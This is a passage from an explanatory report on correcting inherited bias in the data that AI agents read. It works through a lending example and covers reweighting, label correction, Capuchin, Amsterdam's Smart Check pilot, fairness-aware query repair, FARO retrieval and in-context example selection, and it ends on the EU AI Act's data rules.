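Group B makes up only a tenth of the lender's table, but adding more borrowers who pay through the same faulty channel would not correct its repayment rate. The group already has 1,000 borrowers, and the new ones would also show a rate of about 68%. More records would help a group with very few, because an 80% repayment rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 20 borrowers and 2 points with 400. Records of people the agent refuses are harder to get, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random and accept the losses.

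Giving B's existing records more weight is easy, but it doesn't correct the fault. If each B borrower counts nine times, so that the two groups carry equal weight, B's repayment rate is (9 × 680)/(9 × 1,000), which is still 68%. The overall repayment rate, however, falls from 78.8% to 74%. An agent that ignored groups and applied the 75% rule would therefore approve everyone before the change and refuse everyone after it.

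Resampling has a similar effect, but copies or deletes rows instead of weighting them. Copying the records of 20 people ten times would satisfy a coverage threshold of 100 without adding any information. Deleting rows can do more damage. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that random undersampling, which deletes rows with the more common outcome until the two outcomes are equally common, may have undesired effects on fairness. In the lender's table, it would keep all 2,120 borrowers recorded as not repaying and a random 2,120 of the 7,880 recorded as repaying. The repayment rate would fall to about 52% in A and 36% in B, so the gap would grow from 12 points to more than 15.

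### Reweighting by group and outcome

A more elaborate method gives a separate weight to each combination of group and outcome. Developers use it to prepare training data in which the outcome no longer depends on the group. For group g and outcome y, the weight is:

weight(g, y) = Pr(g) × Pr(y) / Pr(g, y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the table. For B borrowers recorded as having repaid, the weight is 0.1 × 0.788 / 0.068, or about 1.16.

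| | Recorded borrowers | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 7,200 | 0.985 | 7,092 |
| Group A, not repaid | 1,800 | 1.060 | 1,908 |
| Group B, repaid | 680 | 1.159 | 788 |
| Group B, not repaid | 320 | 0.663 | 212 |

Both groups now show a repayment rate of 78.8%, and the agent would approve everyone. This is close to the true 80%, but only because the true rates happen to be equal. The formula uses no information about the lost repayments. If 68% of group B had repaid, it would produce the same weights and the same 78.8%, and the lender would lend based on a figure almost 11 points too high.

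### Correcting the outcomes

The repair that fits the lender's fault uses the loss rate directly. If a channel loses a share l of a group's repayments and nothing else goes wrong, then:

true repayment rate = recorded rate / (1 − l)

For B, this is 0.68/0.85, which restores the true 80%. The correction fixes the average but does not identify the 120 borrowers whose repayments are missing. It can also give wrong rates for smaller groups within B. If half of B's borrowers used a channel that lost 30% of their repayments and the other half lost none, the recorded rates would be 56% and 80%. Dividing both by 0.85 would give 66% and 94%, although the true rate is 80% in each half.

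When the loss rate is unknown, any number of the 320 borrowers recorded as not having repaid may have repaid, so group B's true repayment rate could be anywhere from 68% to 100%. Guessing the loss rate is risky because a small error can reverse the agent's decision. The corrected repayment rate reaches the lender's 75% threshold when the loss rate is about 9.3%, so an analyst who assumed 9% would have the agent refuse everyone in group B, while one who assumed 10% would have it approve them all.

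The audit's check of 100 recorded non-repayers against bank statements gives a much better estimate. It would put B's rate at about 80%, give or take about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to apply the 75% rule. A label that measures the wrong thing needs a different correction. For the health-risk program, researchers replaced medical cost with chronic conditions.

Software can also estimate which labels are wrong from the data alone. One common tool, cleanlab, trains a model to predict the recorded outcome and flags rows whose labels have a low predicted probability. It works best on scattered mistakes. In the lender's table the mistakes form a pattern, so a model given each borrower's group or payment channel would learn that the affected borrowers are recorded as repaying less often. It would then assign the false non-repayments a higher probability, making cleanlab less likely to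 flag them.

### Filling in missing values

Deleting incomplete rows can bias a sample, and *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that altering them can too. One common method fills blank numbers with the column's average, which mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose group A makes up about 90% of borrowers and group B the rest. Income averages $50,000 in A and $40,000 in B, and is blank for a random 5% of A and 20% of B. Filling every blank with the average recorded income, about $49,100, raises B's average to about $41,800. A fifth of B's borrowers now appear to earn about as much as a typical borrower from A, and some of them could get loans they can't afford.

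Using B's own average would avoid this shift, but it would still give 200 different people the same income. Marking the field as unknown preserves the fact that the lender doesn't know their incomes.

A blank can also carry information. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a Californian census dataset. People under 18 have no recorded occupation because the question does not apply to them. Filling the blanks with the most common occupation would wrongly assign it to all of them.

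### When routine cleaning makes decisions less fair

The same study is the largest test of how routine cleaning affects fairness. It used five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and three standard kinds of model. Guha and colleagues looked for errors already in the data, whereas most earlier work added artificial ones. They then applied common automatic repairs, filling in missing values, replacing extreme values with typical ones, and flipping labels that cleanlab flagged as wrong. They trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, repair and model type, 26,400 in all. They compared models trained on the cleaned data with models trained on the original, measuring predictive parity (equal precision across groups) and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates).

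| Type of error repaired | Fairness got worse | No significant change | Fairness improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 23.6% | 59.3% | 17.1% |
| Extreme values | 19.6% | 72.2% | 8.2% |
| Labels judged wrong | 33.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% |

Cleaning usually had no significant effect on fairness, but when it did, it more often made fairness worse than better. Developers who measured only accuracy could easily miss this. Flipping suspect labels improved accuracy in 90.5% of combinations and never reduced it, but it made fairness worse in a third of them.

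Guha and colleagues corrected these figures in an extended version from 2024, after finding that the benchmark software they had built on sometimes mixed up which results belonged to which cleaning method. They fixed the fault and ran the whole study twice to check that the results matched. In the corrected results for missing values, with the two fairness measures combined, cleaning made fairness worse in 29.6% of cases and better in 22.7%. The overall direction is the same as before, but the results differ by measure. Equal opportunity got worse in 37.0% of cases and improved in 14.8%, while predictive parity got worse in 22.2% and improved in 30.6%. In lending, this pattern would favour the lender's interest in avoiding bad loans over the interest of borrowers who would repay.

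The general warning has held up better than any advice about a particular technique. In the 2024 version, repairing extreme values is very likely to reduce accuracy, whereas in the original it improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. The 2024 version also finds that flipping labels tends to improve equal opportunity and harm predictive parity. Filling in missing values improved fairness between groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as Black women and white men.

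An invented example shows how a neutral rule can single out a group. Under one of the study's rules, a value is extreme if it lies outside the middle half of the column's values by more than 1.5 times the width of that half, known as the interquartile range. Suppose A's borrowers pay between $900 and $1,100 a month and B's pay between $225 and $275 a week, all recorded in one column. Since A makes up 90% of the table, the middle half consists entirely of A's payments, and anything below about $770 counts as extreme. The rule would flag all 1,000 borrowers in B and none in A. Replacing the flagged values with the column's average would then record every B borrower as paying about $925 a week.

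The study could not check whether the flagged values were wrong, because nobody has a verified version of these datasets. Missing values were more common in disadvantaged groups in four of six comparisons, but the other types of error showed no consistent pattern. Either those errors are spread evenly or the detection tools miss the ones that affect smaller groups. The researchers also scored label repairs against labels they had left unrepaired. Some of the apparent harm might therefore come from the labels used for scoring, a risk that Leininger and colleagues see in any test on biased data.

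The order of the steps matters too. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) tested a pipeline that removed malicious entries, removed duplicates and reduced unfairness. On one dataset, doing the fairness step first gave a less fair result than doing it last, because the later steps changed the data it had adjusted. An organisation that reweights its data and then deletes duplicates would face the same problem. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey, treats it as an open question whether developers can adapt existing cleaning methods to respect fairness or will need new ones.

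### How Capuchin repairs a dataset

Some records are accurate but describe unfair decisions. A university's files might correctly show that it used to reject women for reasons it no longer accepts, and a model trained on those files would learn to do the same. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that edits a copy of the data before training. The system does not need a full account of what causes what, but a person must make one judgement.

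That judgement divides the columns into admissible and inadmissible ones. A column is admissible if the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome through it. In the Berkeley admissions case, the user might count the applicant's choice of department as admissible. Every other column is inadmissible. Hobbies might be one, because a preference for applicants with certain hobbies could be a hidden preference for men.

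The next step states fairness as a conditional independence. Among people who match on the admissible columns, the outcome must be unrelated to the protected attribute and the inadmissible columns:

Pr(outcome | group, inadmissible, admissible) = Pr(outcome | admissible)

Within each department, knowing an applicant's gender and hobbies should not help predict the decision. Salimi and colleagues prove that if the training data meet this condition, a model that closely reproduces the patterns in those data will be fair by their definition.

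Databases have no built-in way to enforce a statement about probabilities, so Capuchin translates it into a rule about rows, called a multivalued dependency. To test the rule, the admissions table is split into two tables, one with department and decision, the other with department, gender and hobbies. The rule holds if joining them on department produces exactly the original rows. If a department admitted some men but rejected every woman who applied, the join produces rows for admitted women. Those rows aren't in the original table, so the table breaks the rule.

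There are two simple ways to fix this. Capuchin can insert a row for an admitted woman, or it can delete the row for the rejected woman, which would leave the department with no women at all. Both satisfy the rule but ignore how many people each row stands for. Capuchin therefore numbers identical rows, so that three rejected men count as three rows, and applies the rule to the numbered table. The paper gives an abstract example, which would look like this for one department:

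| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Men rejected | 3 | 2 |
| Men admitted | 2 | 2 |
| Women rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Women admitted | 0 | 1 |

The repair deletes two rows and inserts one. The admission rate goes from 40% for men and zero for women to 50% for both.

A real dataset has an enormous number of possible repairs, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Capuchin uses a solver that must satisfy the fairness rule and keeps as many of the original rows as it can. A simpler version applies the reweighting formula separately within each category of the admissible columns.

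#### Results on the Adult data

The main test used the Adult survey data, with about 48,000 rows. The researchers treated gender as the protected attribute, marital status as inadmissible, and columns such as occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible. They trained three kinds of model to predict high income, then compared men and women who matched on the admissible columns:

discrimination ratio = (odds of a high-income prediction for men) / (odds for women)

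Every version of the repair moved the models' ratios closer to 1, which would mean no difference. The most flexible version, which enforced only a small part of the fairness rule, removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%. The repairs reduced bias about as much as deleting gender and marital status from the data, but kept much more of the accuracy. The remaining bias was usually not statistically significant and generally favoured women. Each repair took 40 seconds or less.

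These results are for models trained on repaired data and tested on unrepaired data. This is a realistic test of training, but it provides little evidence about an agent that reads rows directly. The results also depend on which columns the researchers declared admissible. They declared occupation admissible, so any discrimination that works through occupation remains, as it does in HypDB's corrected figures.

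Capuchin would be a poor choice for the lender. With no admissible columns, its simplest version would set both groups' repayment rates to 78.8%, as ordinary reweighting did, whether or not any repayments were missing from the records. Declaring past repayment history admissible would make the refusals count as fair, as conditional statistical parity did. The method suits columns that record somebody's decision, such as "admitted" or "approved". The only sound way to correct a column that records a fact, such as "repaid", is to find out what happened.

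### Training copies and live records

An invented row that improves the overall pattern in a training copy harms no one in particular, because the model only uses it as an example to learn from. But each row in an operational database stands for a real person or payment. Inserting a borrower would record a debt for money nobody had borrowed, and deleting one would let a real borrower escape a debt. The accounts would no longer balance, and an agent looking up a customer might find a history that never happened.

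A live record should change only when there is evidence about the person it describes, and then it should change promptly. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of an algorithm that checks whether a benefits applicant has too much wealth to qualify. If the applicant used to be too wealthy but no longer is, the algorithm will use the current figure only if the municipality has updated the record. Reweighting the other applicants would not correct the outdated figure.

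For everything else, the organisation can leave the original table alone and build a corrected one beside it. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table and recalculates its contents whenever someone reads it. Suppose the lender keeps a table called `corrections`, with one row for each borrower whose bank statements its staff have checked:

```sql
CREATE VIEW loans_corrected AS
SELECT l.customer_id, l.customer_group,
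       COALESCE(c.repaid, l.repaid) AS repaid,
       c.evidence
FROM loans l
LEFT JOIN corrections c ON c.customer_id = l.customer_id
```

`COALESCE` takes the first value that isn't null, so the view shows the checked outcome where there is one and the original entry elsewhere. Staff can see what they changed and why, and can undo a change by deleting its row from `corrections`. The view uses a `LEFT JOIN` because an inner join would drop every borrower nobody had checked.

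If staff had checked only 100 of B's 320 recorded non-repayers and found 38 repayments, this view would show a rate of 71.8%, still below the threshold. The lender therefore also needs a small derived table of group rates, with the 80% estimate from the sample, its margin of error and the date. An agent could use the view for a person's history and the derived table for a group's repayment rate.

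Neither corrected version helps if the agent reads the original table, and an agent looking for loans would probably choose a table named `loans`. The lender could prevent this by giving the agent permission to read only the corrected versions. In an overview published the same year as Capuchin, Salimi and colleagues go further and propose treating fairness conditions like a database's other integrity rules, by preserving and enforcing them at every stage from data collection to use.

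### A field test in Amsterdam

Amsterdam is one of the few organisations to have published what happened when it repaired its data and then used the result on real people. Its Smart Check system, a machine-learning model rather than an AI agent, gave each welfare application a risk score and selected those that staff should investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model only advised, and that several employees reviewed a case before anyone made a decision. Even so, applicants under investigation could have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit.

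Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, income and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these records. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process selected only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.

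Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that groups should share the burden of needless investigations equally. Lighthouse Reports, whose journalists had the city run their tests on the real data, gives this and other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
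| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. But a flag on a Dutch citizen was more often a mistake than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant, as the last row of the table shows. The percentages also imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications were marked in the data as worth investigating. That difference could reflect real errors in the applications or caseworkers' habits, and it is impossible to tell which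 from the records.

The city responded by reweighting the training data by nationality and outcome. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the other cases it did the reverse. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, but the gap in the last row of the table grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Based on its own tests, the city stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

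It then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time the bias ran in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also sent more people for investigation, although the aim was to send fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right ones.

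The reason for the reversal is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff for flagging people was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change of direction. Reweighting may have balanced the groups in the training data, but real applicants differed from that data. Salimi and colleagues prove a similar limit for Capuchin. Its guarantee carries over to new data only if, among people with the same values in the admissible columns, groups and inadmissible characteristics have the same distribution as in the training data. Past investigations are a selected set of cases, so Amsterdam had little reason to expect the distributions to match.

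Some of the difference may also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 120 women and about 98 men. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the model treated women and men alike.

Reweighting also may not have suited the suspected fault. If caseworkers had judged some groups more harshly, the labels were wrong, and changing how much each one counted could not correct them. Having staff rejudge a random sample of past applications, with the applicants' nationality hidden, would have addressed the fault more directly.

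Members of the project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, although it had found in its own tests that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

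## Can the query or the retrieved records be corrected instead?

An organisation can also change what the agent receives without changing its tables. It can adjust the query, pass on different documents, or choose different rows to show a model as examples. These changes are quick to make and easy to undo. But most of them aim for balance between groups in the output, and balanced output can still be false. Researchers have tested these methods on public datasets and small sets of questions, not on agents that work with live operational data.

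### Finding a nearby query

HypDB rewrites a query so that it compares like with like. Other methods rewrite a query to change which people it returns. The simplest case is a range query, which selects rows whose values fall between set limits, such as customers with incomes from $60,000 to $80,000. Shetiya, Swift and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-Aware Range Queries for Selecting Unbiased Data*, start from the user's range and look for the most similar range whose output meets a balance condition. One such condition is:

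|n_A − n_B| ≤ d

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group in the result, and d is the largest difference the user will accept.

Suppose the income range returns 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, and d is 10. Lowering the bottom limit to $55,000 adds 5 people from A and 20 from B, which gives 55 and 50. Raising it to $65,000 instead leaves 25 from each group. Both new ranges meet the condition. Each one's similarity to the original is the number of people both queries return divided by the number either returns. This is 80/105, or 76%, for the wider range and 50/80, or 63%, for the narrower one, so the wider range is the better repair.

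A user may care more about having enough people from each group than about balance. Shahbazi and colleagues also review coverage-based rewriting, developed by Accinelli and colleagues, which loosens a query until the result has a minimum number of records from each group. The same idea would correct the earlier postcode query, because the query itself caused the fault by skipping postcodes with fewer than 100 borrowers, which left out all of group B. A coverage requirement for B would lower that cutoff to 50.

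#### A scholarship query and two repairs

Ranked results need a different condition, because position matters as well as presence. Campbell, Stoyanovich and Silberstein (2024), in *Query Refinement for Diverse Top-k Selection*, give the example of a foundation that awards scholarships to six students, with extra money for the top three. It considers members of a robotics club with a grade average of at least 3.7 and ranks them by their score on the SAT, an American admissions test. In SQL, this is roughly:

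```sql
SELECT DISTINCT s.id, s.sat
FROM students s JOIN activities a ON a.id = s.id
WHERE s.gpa >= 3.7
  AND a.activity IN ('robotics')
ORDER BY s.sat DESC LIMIT 6
```

The foundation wants at least three women among the six and at most one student from a high-income family among the top three. The original query fails on both counts. One repair changes a single line:

```sql
  AND a.activity IN ('robotics', 'science olympiad')
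```

Another repair admits members of a game development club and lowers the minimum grade to 3.6.

| | Original query | Add Science Olympiad | Add game development, lower grade to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among the six | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High-income students in the top three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Original winners who keep a scholarship | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance between the conditions | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
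| Distance between the top threes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The distance between conditions is the relative change in each number plus the share of listed activities that appear in only one of the two queries. Adding Science Olympiad is the smaller change by this measure, but it replaces half the winners, while the other repair replaces only one. Adding Science Olympiad also takes a scholarship away from a low-income woman who had qualified under the original rule, which the group totals don't show. Campbell and colleagues let the user choose which distance to minimise. They also prove that adjusting the query can't meet some requirements, in which case their system looks for a query that comes close.

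### Repairing a query under a fairness measure

Measures such as demographic parity compare rates, and a rate can rise or fall when a query admits more people. This makes the search for a repair harder. Algarni, Glavic and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Query Repair for Aggregate Constraints*, developed a method that handles such measures. In their example, an employer's query selects computer science graduates with a test score of at least 33 and a grade average of at least 3.8. An outside company's model has already marked which applicants to interview. The employer can't change the model, but it will change the query to meet this condition:

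(men marked for interview / men selected) − (women marked for interview / women selected) ≤ 0.2

A repair may change only the values in the query's conditions. The number of possible repairs still grows quickly. For example, three conditions on columns with 100 distinct values each allow about a million combinations. This search is NP-hard, as is Capuchin's search for the best repair.

Algarni and colleagues save time in two ways. They first divide the table into clusters of similar rows and store the counts for each cluster. If a cluster's test scores run from 27 to 34, the method can skip the whole cluster when a query requires at least 37. They also test many candidate queries at once by calculating the lowest and highest values the measure could take for any of them. In one small example, every minimum test score from 33 to 37 gives a gap of at least 0.5, so the method rejects them all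 together.

In tests on health and income data, which used 50,000 rows by default, the stored counts made the search at least ten times faster than trying every candidate in turn. Testing candidates in groups made it up to another ten times faster, but helped little when a suitable repair was close to the original query. In a separate test on tables of up to 500,000 rows, running time grew roughly in proportion to table size.

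A query can meet a condition on rates without helping anyone. Suppose the employer's query selects 20 men, of whom the model marks 12 for interview, and 10 women, of whom it marks 3, so the rates are 60% and 30%. A lower test-score requirement then admits 10 more men, none of whom the model marks. The men's rate falls to 40% and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, so the repaired query passes, but the employer still interviews the same people. The method accepts several conditions at once, so the employer could also require a minimum number of women marked for interview.

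### How FARO chooses documents

A system that retrieves documents can choose which ones to pass to the model and in what order. Zhao and colleagues developed FARO (Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization) for this purpose. It uses the linear relation they measured between documents and answers to predict the bias before the model answers. FARO then solves this problem:

maximise total relevance, subject to |R| ≤ 0.1

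R is the predicted bias score. On the gender questions, a model that always answers would have to choose the woman between 45% and 55% of the time.

The limit applies to the whole set of questions, so the best documents for one question depend on those chosen for all the others. To separate the questions, FARO starts from a penalty on R² and replaces the curve with straight lines that touch it, using the identity:

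z² = max over θ of (2θz − θ²)

Each line amounts to a fixed price on bias, μ. At a given price, the value of putting a document in position p is:

adjusted score = relevance − (μ / number of questions) × w_p × a

As before, w_p is the weight of position p, and a is 1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man. This formula does not depend on the documents chosen for other questions.

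Suppose a question has two positions, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and three candidate documents. Two are about men, with relevance 0.86 and 0.84, and one is about a woman, with relevance 0.82. If μ divided by the number of questions is −0.05, the main options are:

| First document | Second document | Total relevance | Total adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (0.86) | Man (0.84) | 1.70 | 1.665 |
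| Man (0.86) | Woman (0.82) | 1.68 | 1.665 |
| Woman (0.82) | Man (0.86) | 1.68 | 1.695 |

FARO would put the woman first, which would lower relevance by 0.02. With 20 candidates and five positions, each question has about 1.86 million possible lists, but a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. FARO repeats this search with 81 different weights on bias, between −20 and 20, and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is within the limit. The solution for each question is exact for a given weight, but the overall result is approximate because FARO tries only those 81 weights.

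#### Bias, relevance and speed

Zhao and colleagues compared FARO with linear programming, a standard method that solves the problem for all questions together, first allowing fractions of documents and then rounding to whole ones. They used the same four models and questions as in their experiments on document mixes. In these selected results, a relevance of 1 means the most relevant documents among the 20 candidates, and 0 means the least relevant.

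| Model, topic and number of documents | Bias with ordinary retrieval | Bias with FARO | Relevance with FARO | Bias with linear programming | Relevance with linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gender, 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.91 |
| Llama, gender, 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, gender, 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 | −0.28 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, politics, 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.00 | −0.155 | 1.00 |
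| Qwen, politics, 3 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 | No solution | No solution |

FARO brought the bias closer to zero in 23 of 24 settings. The measured bias was within the limit in 17 of them, compared with 12 for linear programming. The misses were due to wrong predictions. For Gemma on politics, for example, FARO kept the documents ordinary retrieval would have chosen because it predicted that their bias was already acceptable.

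Balancing the results generally reduced relevance more for gender than for politics, because the collection had fewer biographies of women to choose from. The relevance score comes from the retriever and measures how similar a document is to the question, so it doesn't measure whether the model's answers got better or worse.

The published results also give refusal rates only for ordinary retrieval, so some of the improvement could come from models, especially Gemma, refusing more questions.

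Linear programming usually kept slightly more relevance, and on these small problems it was usually faster, though both methods took less than half a second. Linear programming found no solution in two of the Qwen settings. FARO did return documents there, probably because it can return a result that only comes close to the limit. FARO was also faster on larger problems. With 100 candidates per question, it was slightly faster even for 25 questions, and its lead grew with more questions.

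### Choosing the rows a model sees

An agent that reads only a sample of a table can miss a small group by chance. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Stratified Fair Range Summaries*, avoid this by fixing the number of records from each group, then drawing them at random within the group. Their samples are also meant to include at least one record from any range that covers more than a set share of the table. Giving a small group more than its share of the table leaves fewer places for the larger group, so the sample has to grow to cover the larger group equally well. If the larger group makes up 90% of the table but only half of the sample, the sample has to be about 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) as large as a proportional one.

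Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many tables and can then learn a new task from example rows in their input, without retraining. Unlike language models, they take numbers directly. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three ways of preparing the example rows. The first adjusts each column to remove its correlation with the protected attribute. The second includes equal numbers of rows from each group. The third trains a separate classifier to guess each person's group and keeps only the rows where the classifier can't rule out either group at 95% confidence.

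These are the results for the model TabPFN on Alabama survey data, where the task was to predict who earned at least $50,000:

| Preparation of the example rows | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy when TabPFN guesses gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 14.2 points | 5.5 points | 77.2% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 81.0% | 14.1 points | 5.4 points | 77.1% |
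| Correlation removed | 81.4% | 26.8 points | 27.4 points | 100% |
| Only rows of uncertain gender | 80.1% | 8.9 points | 3.3 points | 51.3% |

Removing correlations with gender nearly doubled the gap in positive predictions because the adjustment revealed each person's gender. Suppose women work 3.4 fewer hours a week than men on average, and the table records whole hours. With equal numbers of each, the method adds 1.7 hours for every woman and subtracts 1.7 for every man. A 40-hour week becomes 41.7 for a woman and 38.3 for a man, so the decimal reveals the person's gender. When Kenfack and colleagues adjusted only the example rows and left the new cases unchanged, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 53.8%, and its predictions were fairer than when no data was adjusted.

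Equalizing group sizes made little difference, which suggests that unequal sizes were not the main cause of the gap. Choosing rows by uncertainty reduced the gap in positive predictions on seven of eight datasets, though some reductions were tiny. It reduced the gap in true positive rates on only five. On a public health insurance task where the gaps were already small, both gaps grew and accuracy fell by three points. The method also leaves the model fewer rows to learn from, which Kenfack and colleagues consider the main reason for lower accuracy.

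#### Examples and instructions for language models

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, worked with language models, including Llama 3 and Claude Sonnet. The models read each row as text and predicted facts such as income or credit risk. The study tried four ways of bringing selection rates for men and women closer together:

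- A model wrote and revised fairness instructions over 100 rounds, using the results of earlier instructions as feedback.
- The researchers tuned part of the prompt as numbers instead of words, with a penalty for unequal predictions.
- They gave the model examples of similar people of the same gender as the person in question, and varied the share with positive outcomes separately for men and women.
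- The model reviewed a batch of its own predictions and changed borderline ones until the rates were closer.

The study reports that these methods improved demographic parity while keeping overall performance high. But plain instructions may not be enough. In one example, the model gave the positive label to 35% of men and 23% of women, even though the prompt called for equal probability. The researchers also used the same test cases to choose the best instructions and to measure parity, so the instructions may work less well on new cases.

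The method that varies the examples is the closest to correcting retrieved records, but it doesn't make them more accurate. It used the model's own earlier predictions as outcomes because the researchers assumed true outcomes were unavailable. If the lender used this method, it could show the agent mostly successful loans for applicants from B and a less favourable selection for applicants from A. The approval rates might then match, but the agent could no longer learn from the examples how often either group repaid.

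### False records behind a balanced result

None of these methods can recover the lender's lost repayments. Equal numbers of files from A and B would still show repayment rates of 80% and 68%. Choosing rows by uncertainty might remove the false entries by accident, because the payment channel would identify its users as members of B. But if everyone in B used that channel, the model would have no examples from B.

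Repairing the approval rule is no safer. Suppose the lender requires equal approval rates for A and B. Lowering the 75% threshold to 68% would meet this requirement by approving everyone, but raising it slightly above 80% would also meet it, by refusing everyone. Raising the threshold is the smaller change, about 7% compared with 9%, so a search for the nearest repair could return it. A second condition, such as a minimum number of approvals, would rule that out. The lower threshold would then give B's borrowers the loans they should have had, but it would approve them even if only 68% had really repaid, and it would approve any other group with a true repayment rate of 70%.

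### Knowing who belongs to which group

The system needs to know each person's group to test whether a result is balanced, but Campbell and colleagues point out that their method needs this information only while choosing the new query. The repaired scholarship rule doesn't mention gender and sets the same requirements for every applicant. They contrast this with changing a finished ranking to include more people from one group, which treats individuals differently because of their group. The two approaches do differ in this way, although someone still chose the repaired rule for its effect on women.

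The other methods depend on group labels more directly. FARO needs a group label for every document, which is awkward when a case file concerns several people, and it handles only two groups at a time. Cherepanova and colleagues' method for choosing examples requires the gender of the person the model is deciding about. Kenfack and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset to train their group classifier, and warn that predicting a protected attribute may be unlawful in some countries.

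Estimated labels could also make a repair stop too early, because labelling errors can shrink the measured gap. With the error rates in the earlier example, a query that reduced the measured gap to 10 points could leave a true gap of almost 17.

### When the new query answers a different question

A distance formula doesn't account for what a condition means. In the method by Algarni and colleagues, replacing one category with another always counts as the same amount of change, so a switch from computer science to electrical engineering counts the same as a switch to art history. An earlier system, Erica, proposed relaxing "at least four children" to "at least one". Algarni and colleagues address this problem by listing several repairs in order of distance, so that the user can pick the one closest to what they meant. An agent working alone would have to make that choice itself, and should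 at least report both the original query and the one it ran.

Changing a query's condition makes sense when the condition is a matter of policy. The foundation chose 3.7 as its minimum grade and can reasonably choose 3.6. But if a manager asks how many borrowers are more than 60 days late, a query that counts those more than 45 days late gives the wrong answer, even if the result is more balanced.

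Balance can be the wrong aim for retrieved documents too. Zhao and colleagues tested questions with two acceptable answers, and they say that equal numbers are "not a general requirement" for arbitrary questions. A question about whether a particular borrower repaid has only one answer, and the agent needs the document that contains it. Balancing outcomes would be worse for the lender's agent that reads ten past files and approves a loan if at least eight show repayment. If every set contained five repaid and five unpaid loans, the agent would refuse every applicant from both groups.

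## What does the law require of the records behind a decision?

Some laws on automated decisions cover the data that developers use to train and test a system, and others cover the data that the system reads when it decides about a person. Inherited bias enters when the system reads the data, so rules on training data mostly don't cover it. The rules that do apply are often older than AI and cover a clerk or a fixed program as well as an agent. Courts have had little chance to apply them to agents built on language models, so parts of what follows are interpretation.

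### Training data and input data in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to examine training, validation and testing data for bias and ensure that they are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 26(4) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Input data are the data a system receives or fetches and uses to produce its output.

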